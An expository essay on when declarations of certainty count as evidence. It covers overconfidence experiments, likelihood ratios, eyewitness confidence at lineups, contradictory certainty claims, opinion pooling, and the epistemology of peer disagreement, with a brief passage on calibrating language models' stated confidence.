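Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known experiments in 1977 as "Knowing with Certainty". According to Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the participants answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, from 0.5 for a guess to 1 for certainty. When they gave a probability of 1, they were right only 70 to 85 per cent of the time.

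Perhaps people write 1 when they mean "very likely". To check this, a second experiment had participants state odds, which have no upper limit. The questions named two causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and asked which was more common in the United States. Stated odds matched accuracy fairly well up to about 3 to 1, but beyond that accuracy hardly improved. Participants who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73 per cent of the time, when they should have been right 99 per cent of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time. People who had heard a twenty-minute lecture on how odds worked still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been correct.

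The researchers also tested whether people would bet money on these answers. Of 42 participants, 39 were willing to bet on answers to which they had given odds of at least 50 to 1, and together they would have lost more than $140. In another version, the researchers actually played the bets, and 13 of 19 participants agreed to take part. All of them would have lost money if the researchers had not waived the losses. A willingness to bet is good evidence that a speaker means what she says, but these participants were still wrong on 12 per cent of these answers, about six times as often as odds of 50 to 1 imply.

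Early critics objected that the questions were obscure or trivial. Plous replies that later studies found similar results with everyday judgments. In one series of more than 10,000 predictions about their own and other people's behaviour, participants were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Overconfidence also varies with the difficulty of the task. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, 53 per cent of the answers were right but the average confidence was 68 per cent. On easier tasks the gap shrank, and people who were right more than 80 per cent of the time were often underconfident. So the figure of 70 to 85 per cent describes answers people called certain on particular sets of questions, and it should not be expected to hold for other subjects, such as train times.

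### Why the share of right answers is not the likelihood ratio

If 80 per cent of the answers that someone calls certain are right, the odds that such an answer is right are 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of her saying "I am certain" is how often she says it when she is right divided by how often she says it when she is wrong. Neither rate can be calculated from the 80 per cent figure alone, so the ratio need not be 4. For example, if 80 per cent of all her answers are right, the ratio is 1, and her saying that she is certain adds no evidence.

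Suppose four people each answer 1,000 questions and call 250 of their answers certain. For each of them, 200 of those 250 answers are right. They differ only in how many questions they get right overall:

| Right answers out of 1,000 | Right answers called certain | Wrong answers called certain | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| 700 | 29% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 800 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
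| 900 | 22% | 50% | 0.4 |

The ratio equals the odds that an answer is right when the person is certain of it, divided by the odds that an answer from that person is right overall. For the second person, that is 4 divided by 7/3, or about 1.7. The fourth person is right 80 per cent of the time when she is certain and more than 90 per cent of the time when she is not, so a listener who knows this should trust her less when she says she is certain.

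Calibration is also different from the likelihood ratio. Plous imagines someone who is right 50 per cent of the time when she is 70 per cent confident, 60 per cent when she is 80 per cent confident, and 70 per cent when she is 90 per cent confident. She is always overconfident by 20 points, but her confidence is still informative. If she uses the three levels equally often, a statement that she is 90 per cent confident has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Someone who says "80 per cent" every time and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help listeners tell which of her answers to trust.

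In a survey that Plous ran with Philip Zimbardo in 1984, confidence was almost no evidence that an answer was right. About 3,500 readers of *Psychology Today* read ten descriptions of American and Soviet military policy with the countries' names removed, and had to say which superpower each described. They got an average of 4.9 out of 10, slightly below the 5 expected from guessing. The most confident readers averaged 5.1. A right answer was therefore only about 1.08 times as likely as a wrong one to have come from one of these readers. Two-thirds of them were men, compared with half of the whole sample, and they were twice as likely as the other readers to want more defence spending. Their confidence seems to have had more to do with their politics than with the descriptions.

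### Experts and feedback

Some experts are much better calibrated. Plous reports that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain almost perfectly match how often it rains, while doctors diagnosing pneumonia are substantially overconfident. He also cites Gideon Keren's 1987 study, in which expert bridge players showed little or no overconfidence. He points out that forecasters and bridge players regularly get feedback on their judgments.

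Feedback could help people judge how certain to be. A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days and sees rain on 75 of them can tell that her forecasts are too high and lower the next one. A doctor who sends a patient home with antibiotics for suspected pneumonia may never find out whether the diagnosis was right, because the patient would probably have recovered from a milder infection too. People who don't get such feedback can become more certain without becoming more accurate. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, clinical psychologists, graduate students and undergraduates read a man's case history in four parts and answered the same questions about him after each part. They became more confident as they read, but not significantly more accurate, and the psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students'.

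These comparisons don't prove that feedback explains the difference, because forecasting rain and diagnosing pneumonia differ in many other ways. Feedback is not always enough, either. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) describes competitive bridge players who predicted their results before each session and learned their results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident, apparently because they hoped to do better than before.

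Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also state how confident they are, and training can give them feedback. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, studied a model that got about 35 per cent of a set of factual questions right. Before training, it was usually highly confident whether it was right or wrong, and 88.6 per cent of its wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 0.7. Even if every right answer had also come with confidence above 0.7, the likelihood ratio would have been only 1/0.886, or about 1.13, so high confidence was very weak evidence that an answer was right. The training scored a right answer with stated confidence p as 2p − p², and a wrong one as −p². If the chance of a right answer is q, the average score is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. After training, only 3.9 per cent of wrong answers had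 confidence above 0.7, and accuracy had hardly changed. Other models' confidence is more informative to begin with. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, asked models, before they answered, for the probability that they could answer correctly from the information they had. On medical and general questions, two models without special training ranked a case they got right above one they got wrong about 65 to 77 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent.

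### Eyewitnesses at the first lineup

The strongest case for treating declared certainty as evidence comes from eyewitnesses, even though courts have become wary of confident witnesses, with good reason. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70 per cent of them. In every such case that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, the witness was highly confident at the trial. But these cases don't show how often confident witnesses are right, because they include only convictions that turned out to be wrong.

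*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reviews experiments that compare how confident witnesses are with how often they are right. Participants watch a staged or filmed crime, such as a purse snatching, and then look at a lineup, usually of photographs. Some lineups include the culprit, while others include someone who looks similar in his place. The other people in the lineup are fillers, whom the police in a real case would already know to be innocent. Participants pick someone or say that the culprit is not there, and then say how confident they are.

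Wixted and Wells argue that confidence is a good guide only under certain conditions:

- The lineup contains one suspect, and the rest are fillers.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
- The witness says how confident she is at once, before anyone can comment on her choice.

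In 15 experiments designed to meet these conditions, witnesses who picked the suspect and were 90 to 100 per cent confident were right 97.1 per cent of the time on average. Those who were 0 to 20 per cent confident were right 63.7 per cent of the time.

Guilty and innocent suspects were about equally common in most of these experiments, so the odds of guilt before the witness spoke were about even. The likelihood ratio is then 97.1/2.9, or about 33, for a high-confidence identification and 63.7/36.3, or about 1.8, for a low-confidence one. Both ratios include the evidence from the choice as well as from the confidence, but a very confident identification multiplies the odds of guilt by about 19 times as much as a very hesitant one. The figure of 33 is rough, because a small change in a percentage near 100 makes a large change in the odds. The individual experiments ranged from 94.2 to 99.7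 per cent, which correspond to ratios of about 16 and 330.

An identified suspect is less likely to be guilty if the police put people in lineups on weak grounds. If 35 per cent of suspects are guilty, a ratio of 33 means a confidently identified suspect has a 95 per cent chance of being guilty. If only 10 per cent are guilty, the chance falls to 79 per cent. For a hesitant identification, the chances are 49 and 16 per cent. Low rates of guilt are a realistic worry, since more than a third of American investigators in a national survey thought they needed no evidence against someone before putting him in a lineup.

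### Real witnesses in Houston

Because staged crimes are less frightening than robberies and mistakes in the laboratory send nobody to prison, Wixted and Wells also looked at real cases. One of the studies, in which they both took part, covered 348 photo lineups that the robbery division of the Houston police ran in 2013. Each lineup showed one suspect and five fillers. The witnesses did not know the suspects, and the investigators running the lineups did not know which photo showed the suspect. Witnesses who picked someone described their choice as positive, strong tentative or weak tentative.

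Nobody could check these identifications against the truth, so the researchers estimated how many were wrong from the number of fillers that witnesses picked. Witnesses made 89 identifications, 72 of suspects and 17 of fillers. In a fair lineup, a mistaken witness should be about as likely to pick an innocent suspect as any one of the five fillers. The 17 filler picks therefore suggest that witnesses also picked about 17/5, or roughly three, innocent suspects. If so, 69 of the 72 identified suspects were guilty, or 96 per cent. A more detailed statistical model put this figure at about 97 per cent for high-confidence identifications and about 50 per cent for low-confidence ones.

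This estimate depends on the lineups being fair. To check this, the researchers took a random sample of 30 lineups and asked people who had not seen the crimes to pick out the suspect using only a description. They picked the suspect 18 per cent of the time, close to the 17 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that the lineups were fair on average, though some could still have been unfair.

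Of the 89 witnesses who were positive, at least 17 were wrong, because they picked fillers, whom the police knew to be innocent. If the estimate that another three picked innocent suspects is right, 69 of the 89, or 78 per cent, were correct. That falls within the range that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found for quiz answers. The figure for identified suspects is much higher because it leaves out the witnesses who picked fillers, and they made most of the mistakes. When a colleague tells a visitor that a train is at 11:40, the visitor cannot exclude mistakes in this way, because the visitor does not already know which times are wrong.

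A smaller study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, found a similar result. Among witnesses looking at strangers, 26 picked someone quickly and said they were absolutely certain. Of these, 25 chose the suspect, compared with about four expected by chance.

### What the critics measured

Wixted and Wells were arguing against the widespread view that a witness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. New Jersey tells jurors that confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy, and in 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty. In a 2014 brief, the American Psychological Association cited studies that put the correlation between confidence and accuracy at almost zero to 0.29. It also cited an experiment in which up to 40 per cent of witnesses who picked someone were wrong despite being 90 to 100 per cent confident.

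A low correlation between confidence and accuracy does not show that witnesses who say they are certain are unreliable. Suppose that, of 1,000 witnesses, 900 say they are 60 per cent confident and are right 60 per cent of the time, while 100 say they are certain and are always right. The correlation is only 0.25, because most witnesses report the same confidence and many of them are wrong. But a jury could rely completely on the witnesses who were certain. Peter Juslin and colleagues made this general point in 1996, and it led researchers to report accuracy separately for each level of confidence.

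The objection about error rates is partly a dispute about which errors to count. In a 2006 experiment by Neil Brewer and Wells, witnesses who were 90 to 100 per cent confident were right 84.9 per cent of the time, so they look overconfident. That figure counts choosing a filler as a mistake, which is the right way to judge the witnesses. But jurors see only witnesses who picked the suspect, since the police do not prosecute fillers, so Wixted and Wells are right that jurors need to know how accurate those witnesses are.

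In unfair lineups, a witness's high confidence can add almost no evidence. In an experiment by Laura Mickes, Heather Flowe and John Wixted, the innocent suspect was a photo of the culprit with slight changes to his hair colour, skin tone, nose and face. When witnesses saw all the photos at once, 50 per cent picked the guilty suspect if he was there, and 26 per cent picked the innocent one if he was not. The choice alone therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.26, or about 1.9. Highly confident choices of a suspect were right about 70 per cent of the time. If lineups with guilty and innocent suspects were equally common, the choice and the confidence together had a ratio of about 2.3. Dividing 2.3 by 1.9 leaves about 1.2 for the confidence itself.

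High confidence was unreliable here because a witness is confident when a face closely matches her memory, and an innocent man who looks like the culprit matches it too. This can also happen outside the laboratory. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit. The police had found him through a sketch that the victim helped make, so he was bound to resemble the man she remembered. Wixted and Wells recommend that when the police find a suspect this way, they choose fillers who also resemble the sketch.

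Wixted and Wells's average of 97.1 per cent partly depends on assuming that the innocent suspect resembled the culprit no more than anyone else in the lineup did. Most of the experiments had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Wells estimated how often witnesses would have picked one by dividing the number of mistaken choices by the number of people in the lineup. In a 2016 experiment by Melissa Colloff and colleagues, high-confidence identifications were right only about 86 per cent of the time even in fair lineups, a ratio of right to wrong of about 6, and about 66 per cent of the time in unfair ones. Wixted and Wells see no obvious reason why the figure for fair lineups was lower than their average, and they say that researchers do not yet fully understand when high confidence goes with accuracy.

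The conditions also exclude many witnesses. Confidence is a weaker guide when the witness is a child or says that the culprit is not in the lineup. Some police forces still run lineups without the recommended safeguards. A juror who hears that a witness was certain, but hears nothing about the lineup, has no good reason to use a ratio near 33. Hesitation is easier to interpret, because a witness who was unsure at first has a high risk of error however the police ran the lineup.

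### How witnesses become certain before the trial

Jennifer Thompson looked at photographs of possible suspects for nearly five minutes before she picked Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her. "I think this is the guy," she said. The police then encouraged her to believe that she had chosen correctly, and by the trial in 1985 she was confident. The court convicted Cotton largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence exonerated him. Garrett found that in most cases where a misidentified person was later exonerated, the witness had also been hesitant at first and confident in court.

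In experiments, witnesses who have picked the wrong person become much more confident if the officer says something like "Good, you identified the suspect". In a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined many such experiments, the average increase was about one standard deviation, a large effect. The same remark has less effect on witnesses who chose correctly, so it narrows the gap in confidence between accurate and mistaken witnesses and lowers the likelihood ratio of a confident statement. If encouragement made every witness certain by the time of the trial, the ratio would be 1.

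Officers can influence witnesses without meaning to. In a 2001 experiment, Lynn Garrioch and Elizabeth Brimacombe told some lineup administrators which person was supposedly the culprit, although the real culprit was not in any of the lineups. Witnesses who picked that person were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no such expectation. All the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95 per cent of the witnesses thought they had received none.

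A witness's confidence in court may therefore come partly from the police. If jurors count both that part of the witness's confidence and the evidence that made the police suspect the defendant, they count the same evidence twice.

Asking the witness in court how sure she was at the lineup does not solve the problem, because encouragement also changes her memory of how sure she was. In 2000, after DNA evidence had cleared Cotton, Thompson wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been completely confident when she picked his photograph. Wixted and Wells therefore want police to record what witnesses say at the first lineup, preferably on video, and want jurors to judge a witness's reliability by that statement alone.

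## What to do when certainty claims contradict each other

Suppose the visitor asks a second colleague when the last train leaves. She says she is certain it leaves at 11:20, but the first colleague is still certain of 11:40. Both may be sincere and usually right about trains, but the last train cannot leave at both times. A jury has the same problem when one witness is certain that the defendant robbed a shop and another is certain that he was at a wedding in a different town at the time.

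### What a listener can grant

People often try to be fair in such disputes by granting that both sides are certain, which can mean several things. The visitor can grant that both colleagues feel certain, since people who disagree can be equally convinced. He can do this without accepting any claim about the train.

He cannot grant that both are right. He also cannot give credence 1 to both times, because he would then regard a pair of bets as fair even though it was sure to lose him money.

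Both colleagues may be justified, since a justified belief can be false and they may have different grounds. If one remembers the timetable on the platform and the other heard an announcement this morning, each may be responding sensibly to what she knows. It is harder to say whether both could still be justified after telling each other everything they know.

A listener can also accept both declarations of certainty as evidence, since each can make its speaker's claim more probable even though the two claims contradict each other.

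### At most one of them is right

If *n* people are certain of claims that exclude one another, at most one of them is right, so the share who are right is at most 1/*n*, however accurate they usually are. Suppose two people are each right 80 per cent of the time when they say they are certain about a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is correct, and they make their mistakes independently. If one says yes and the other says no, the probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, the same as the probability of the reverse. A listener who started at even odds should stay there. The 80 per cent figure averages over all their answers, including the many on which they would agree, so it no longer applies to either person once the listener knows that they disagree.

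The visitor's case is different because both colleagues may be wrong. Suppose he starts with a credence of 0.3 in each colleague's time and 0.4 that neither is right. Each colleague declares herself certain of her time with probability *t* = 0.8 if it is right and *f* = 0.2 if it is wrong, independently of the other.

| Last train | Credence before | Probability that both declare certainty | Product | Credence after |
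|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.048 | 0.43 |
| 11:20 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.048 | 0.43 |
| Another time | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.14 |

The declarations leave 11:40 and 11:20 equally likely, but multiply the odds of each against "another time" by *t*/*f*, which is 4. After hearing only the first colleague, he should have a credence of 0.63 in 11:40. After hearing the second, he should lower it to 0.43, which is still higher than where he started. He should think that each colleague is more likely to be wrong than right, but that one of them probably knows the time. If he can get to the station by 11:20, he doesn't need to decide which one.

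The same reasoning works for any number of rivals. If one of the *n* claims is true, the probability that all *n* people declare certainty is *t* × *f*ⁿ⁻¹. If none is true, it is *f*ⁿ. The ratio of the first to the second is always *t*/*f*. If ten rival claims start at 0.06 each, the same values of *t* and *f* raise each to only about 0.086. If the rival claims cover every possibility, as "guilty" and "not guilty" do, the declarations cancel out because there is no credence outside the claims to shift to them.

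Contradictory claims of certainty cancel out only if the speakers are equally informative. If the first colleague's declaration has a ratio of 4 and the second's has a ratio of 2, the visitor should think 11:40 twice as likely as 11:20. The number of speakers on each side also matters. If three independent colleagues are certain of 11:40 and one is certain of 11:20, each with a ratio of 4, one declaration on each side cancels and the other two make 11:40 sixteen times as likely as 11:20.

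Declarations of certainty are usually weaker evidence when people make them during a quarrel. Suppose that people who have been contradicted say they are certain 90 per cent of the time when they are right and 80 per cent when they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, and the two declarations would raise the probability of each disputed time only from 0.30 to 0.31.

### Rival certainties in Gassendi, Locke and Hume

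In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes proposed that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true. Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, objected that every thinker believes he clearly perceives the truth he defends, and that people have faced death for opposite opinions. Gassendi wanted a method for telling whether someone who seems to perceive a thing clearly really does. Descartes replied that he had supplied one, which began with clearing away his preconceived opinions. He added that nobody could prove that people who die for their opinions clearly perceive what they stubbornly assert.

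That reply protects Descartes's rule, since a person who is wrong never counts as having perceived clearly. But it makes the rule useless to a listener when two people disagree and both claim to perceive clearly. The listener has to know which of them does before he can apply the rule, and each will say that the other doesn't.

Locke used a similar argument against religious enthusiasts. If the strength of a conviction showed that it came from God, he wrote, contrary opinions would have "the same title to be inspirations", and God would be the father of "opposite and contradictory lights". But his conclusion that strength of conviction is no evidence doesn't follow from the contradiction alone. Two contrary claims can each have some support, even if the support is equal and so can't decide between them. The visitor learns something from the two colleagues' declarations, although both colleagues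 have an equal claim to be believed.

A better argument uses the contradiction to estimate *f*, the rate at which mistaken people are certain. Suppose ten sects hold doctrines that exclude one another, and all ten are certain. At least nine are wrong. If mistaken sects were certain only 20 per cent of the time, the chance that nine would all be certain is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. So *f* must be much higher than that for beliefs of this kind. Because *t* is at most 1, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/*f*. If 90 per cent of mistaken sects are certain, the ratio is no more than 1.11, however often a sect with the true doctrine would be certain. Locke never said how often people are confident when they are right, but his argument doesn't depend on that rate if *f* is high enough.

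This argument works only if nobody picked the sects for their certainty. If a reader has heard of ten sects because they were zealous, and has never heard of two hundred hesitant ones, the reader can't tell from those ten how often mistaken sects are certain.

David Hume applied the same idea to testimony in his 1748 essay on miracles. He thought a miracle would establish the religion it was meant to support. Since the religions contradict one another, he argued, every report of a miracle in one counts against the miracles of all the others. He compared this to a judge hearing two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others say he was two hundred leagues away at the time.

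Even if Hume is right that a miracle establishes a whole religion, which a believer could deny, the contradiction weakens the testimony less than his comparison suggests. Suppose a listener gives each of two rival miracles a credence of 0.001, and confident testimony for either has a ratio of 4. Testimony for the first miracle raises its credence to 0.00399, and testimony for the rival then lowers it to 0.00398. The rival testimony hardly matters because the listener thought the rival miracle very unlikely to begin with, whereas the judge in Hume's comparison starts by taking both stories seriously. Hume's argument is stronger if the reports are evidence about *f*. If at most one religion's miracles happened, then sincere and confident witnesses to miracles are often wrong, and a listener should lower the ratio he gives to all of them.

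### Combining contradictory certainties

A listener might instead take the declarations literally, as credences of 1 and 0 in the same claim, and combine them with a formula. Averaging gives 0.5, whether the two people are experts or have never thought about the subject. Multiplicative pooling, which multiplies their odds, gives no answer because each person has ruled out everything the other thinks possible, so the formula comes to 0/0. The listener cannot fix this by dividing out a speaker's starting credences, because that works only if none of them is zero, as Pettigrew and Weisberg point out.

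Multiplicative pooling gives an answer when credences are just short of certainty, but not a good one. If one person reports 0.999 and the other 0.001, the pooled credence is 0.5. If the first person reports 0.9999 instead, it rises to 0.91. The extra nine shifts the result strongly in her favor, although people who state enormous odds are often much less accurate than the odds imply. If the listener first converts each number into a credence that reflects the speaker's record, opposing claims from two speakers with equally good records cancel out, however many nines they use.

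A well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows how contradictory near-certainties can produce a conclusion that nobody believed. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 0.99 chance of concussion and a 0.01 chance of a tumour. Zadeh was criticising Dempster's rule, a method of combining evidence from separate sources. The rule pairs each of the first doctor's diagnoses with each of the second's and multiplies their numbers:

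| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | Concussion | 0.9801 | No |
| Meningitis | Tumour | 0.0099 | No |
| Tumour | Concussion | 0.0099 | No |
| Tumour | Tumour | 0.0001 | Yes |

The rule then discards every pair that disagrees and scales up the rest to add to 1. Only the last row remains, so the result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

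Multiplicative pooling gives the same result. Easwaran and colleagues extend it to several possibilities by multiplying the credences in each one and scaling the products to add to 1. Here the products for meningitis and concussion are both zero, so a tumour gets a credence of 1. Averaging instead gives 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour.

The strange answer is correct if the first doctor really has ruled out concussion and the second really has ruled out meningitis, because a tumour is then the only diagnosis left. But a listener who hears two doctors disagree this badly should suspect that at least one has ruled out too much. Suppose each doctor moves a probability of 0.001 from their own favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's. Multiplying then gives about 0.48 for meningitis, 0.48 for concussion and 0.05 for a tumour. Cromwell's rule requires this kind of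 small allowance for error, which removes most of the problem.

Complete trust in two people creates a similar difficulty before either has spoken. Pettigrew and Weisberg report a 1995 proof by Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera that if a listener would adopt either of two experts' credences on hearing only that one, and would average them if they differed, he must already be certain that they will not differ. The reason is easy to see for declarations of certainty. If hearing the first colleague say 11:40 would make the visitor certain of it, he gives no credence to her saying it and being wrong. If he trusts the second colleague in the same way, he gives no credence to her being wrong either. So he has ruled out their ever contradicting each other, and when they do, he can't work out from his credences what to think.

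### Whether one body of evidence can justify both

Suppose the two colleagues tell each other everything they know about the timetable and the announcement and still disagree. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence makes only one attitude to a claim rational, so at least one of them is unreasonable. According to permissivism, evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude.

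Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism. She cites Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs after studying the same evidence, though none of them seems irrational. Alvin Goldman had pointed out that two people rarely share all their evidence, since even jurors who hear the same trial have different life experiences. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case, because palaeontologists get their evidence from books and papers, which they can share. If every stray experience counted, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio might have more evidence about dinosaurs than a palaeontologist. She also thinks that the opposing view, uniqueness, requires too much precision, since it implies that a person must see an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, before she may believe that all ravens are black.

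Roger White argued against permissivism in 2005. Suppose the evidence permits believing a claim and also permits believing its denial, and that one pill would make you believe the claim and another its denial. If both beliefs are rational, swallowing a pill at random seems as good a way to reach an opinion as studying the evidence, but anyone who wants the truth would rather study the evidence.

Schoenfield replies that people have epistemic standards, which are ways of forming beliefs from evidence that they expect to lead them to the truth. A pill might give you a belief that your standards do not support, or replace your standards with ones you now trust less. Either way, you have a reason to refuse it. White could ask why you should trust your own standards if other people's are just as rational. Schoenfield admits that you can give no reason that doesn't rely on your own standards, but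 adds that believers in uniqueness cannot independently show that their standards are the only rational ones either.

*Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* (2016) treats her appeal to standards as a useful strategy but argues that her reply doesn't remove the arbitrariness. According to *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, permissivists have concentrated on finding counterexamples and still need to explain when evidence permits several attitudes and when it permits only one. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* adds that permissivism is much less plausible when more than two views compete, as they often do in philosophy. On the other side, Pettigrew and Weisberg criticise a social argument for uniqueness, roughly that people could not rely on one another's conclusions if rational people drew different ones from the same evidence.

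Permissivism supports certainty less well than it supports mere belief. On Schoenfield's view, a believer can think that her own standards are more likely to lead to the truth while admitting that equally rational standards lead to a different conclusion. But if the colleague who says 11:40 admits that equally rational standards lead to 11:20, she concedes that somebody could reason faultlessly from everything she knows and conclude that she is wrong. It is then hard to see how her belief could still have the highest standing a belief can have. So even if permissivism is true, a listener can grant that both colleagues may reasonably believe what they do without granting that both may reasonably be certain.

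### Giving the other person equal weight

Each colleague also has to decide what to believe now that the other disagrees. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence about a question and are equally likely to judge it correctly. Under the equal weight view, when peers disagree, each should think the other just as likely to be right.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for this view with a horse race. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging close finishes. You become confident that horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you were right, then after 100 such disagreements you could conclude that you had been right about 70 times and she about 30, which would make you the better judge. Elga considers it absurd that you could learn this without ever finding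 out who won a race. Even if you were the better judge, comparing your answers with hers would give you no evidence of it.

This argument relies on a principle of independence, which requires people to set aside the reasoning in dispute. This is also why the drugged Alicia could not cite her own conclusion to show that her reasoning was sound. Similarly, the colleague should not argue that the other woman is wrong because she says 11:20 and the train leaves at 11:40. If that were allowed, anyone could dismiss any number of experts by the same argument.

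Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, offers a counterexample. You have moved into a flat whose last tenant, Adams, never told the post office that she had left. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there, because letters for Adams keep arriving. You know that only you and your roommate live there. Lord thinks you may dismiss Priscilla's belief for that reason, although the principle requires you to set that reasoning aside. He grants that you could cite having more evidence than she does, but thinks it bizarre that you could mention having the evidence and not the evidence itself.

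Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, answers with a different example. Wendy is as good a weather forecaster as you are, has the same data, and has been right in half of your past disagreements. You predict rain and she doesn't. You could reason that the data support rain, so she must have misread them, but that plainly isn't a good enough reason to dismiss her forecast. Christensen concludes that you are entitled to dismiss someone like Priscilla because you know more than she does. Once you have decided whom to trust on that basis, you may use your original evidence to explain her mistake. This seems right, and it means that two people who are certain of contradictory claims should find out whether they have the same evidence before either gives way.

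Thomas Kelly defends a steadfast view, on which a person may sometimes hold firm against a peer. In 2005 he argued that if the evidence supports your conclusion and your peer has misjudged it, the two of you are not in the same position. Rationally, she must change her mind and you must keep yours. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, gives the peer's opinion some weight, so the right response depends on both the original evidence and the fact that the two people disagree about it. He objects that on the equal weight view, only their opinions count. Suppose the data support rain to degree 0.2, but two careless forecasters arrive at 0.6 and 0.8. If they split the difference, they get 0.7, which seems reasonable on the equal weight view.

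Defenders of the equal weight view can answer that it is about how to respond to disagreement and does not excuse earlier carelessness. But Kelly is surely right that the original evidence still matters, and an outsider who can read the data should not simply average the forecasts.

His view is less helpful to the people in the dispute. If both colleagues are certain, each thinks they are the one who judged the evidence correctly, so telling them that this person may hold firm gives neither a reason to act differently.

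Kelly also thinks that no principle of independence is needed, because people only have to take account of all their evidence, including the fact that others disagree. Christensen replies by comparing two students. One knows that a test assigns its right answers to five letters at random, so before reading a question she has a credence of 0.2 that C is right. She then sees that the question asks for 2.5 × (9 − 3) and that C is 15, and becomes almost certain of C. The other student does the same calculation, then learns that she had been drugged, like Alicia, and that people on this drug get such sums wrong four times in five. Her credence in 15 should fall to about 0.2. Both students have a calculation that proves the answer and a statistic that supports a credence of 0.2. "Use all your evidence" does not explain why the first student should rely on the calculation and the second on the statistic.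 A principle of independence can, because only the drug gives a reason to doubt the calculation.

### Whether being more certain entitles someone to hold firm

The equal weight view takes into account how certain each person is. In Elga's full statement of the view, the probability you give to being right should equal the probability you would have given it before thinking about the question, if you had known the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances include how much coffee each of you has drunk and how confident each of you was before learning that you disagreed.

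Greater confidence is evidence for a claim to the extent that it has gone with being right in the past. Suppose you and a friend are each right about yes-or-no questions 90 per cent of the time when you are sure and 60 per cent of the time when you are not, and you make your mistakes independently. If you are sure, she is not, and you disagree, the odds that you are right are (0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6), or 6 to 1, so you can remain fairly confident. But if you are right only 70 per cent of the time when you are sure, and she is right 80 per cent of the time when she says she is "fairly sure", the odds are (0.7 × 0.2) to (0.3 × 0.8), or about a 37 per cent chance that you are right. You should then think she is probably right, even though you are more certain than she is.

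A person can sometimes reasonably keep almost all of her confidence when she disagrees with someone who was just as reliable beforehand. In Christensen's example, you and a friend add up some easy numbers. You check your answer, 17, several times on paper and with a calculator. Your friend, who also seems to be checking carefully, announces 13. Two people who really were checking such an easy sum would almost never disagree, so one of you is probably joking, drugged or not paying attention. You know that you are not, so you can conclude that your friend is probably wrong without appealing to the sum itself.

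Suppose careful checkers get the sum wrong once in 10,000 times, and one friend in 100 is joking. If you were careful and your friend disagrees, the odds are about 100 to 1 that you are right. Your certainty helps because you know how you reached it, and she can't be sure of that. If she was careful too, she can reason the same way about you, so you may both be justified in holding firm even though one of you is wrong. This lasts only until you convince each other that you were serious. A waiter who watched you both, and had no reason to think either of you more careful, should think you equally likely to be right from the start.

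Elga treats a dispute over a restaurant bill similarly. You work out that each person owes $28, and your friend says $280, which seems insane to you. If answers that strike you as insane have usually been wrong, you may dismiss hers. But suppose she finds your answer equally insane, and in past disputes of this kind each of you has had to concede about half the time. Then you should think she is just as likely to be right as you are, however absurd $280 seems.

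People who are certain often feel they can see where the other side went wrong. Christensen considers a mathematics test with decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You decide that one answer is a decoy because it counts a 2 twice, and then find that your friend has chosen it. Normally you could conclude that she fell for it. But suppose the test has just as many correct answers that look like decoys, and your friend has been right as often as you have in past disputes of this kind. You would still have a detailed explanation of her supposed mistake, but it would no longer be a good reason to dismiss her answer.

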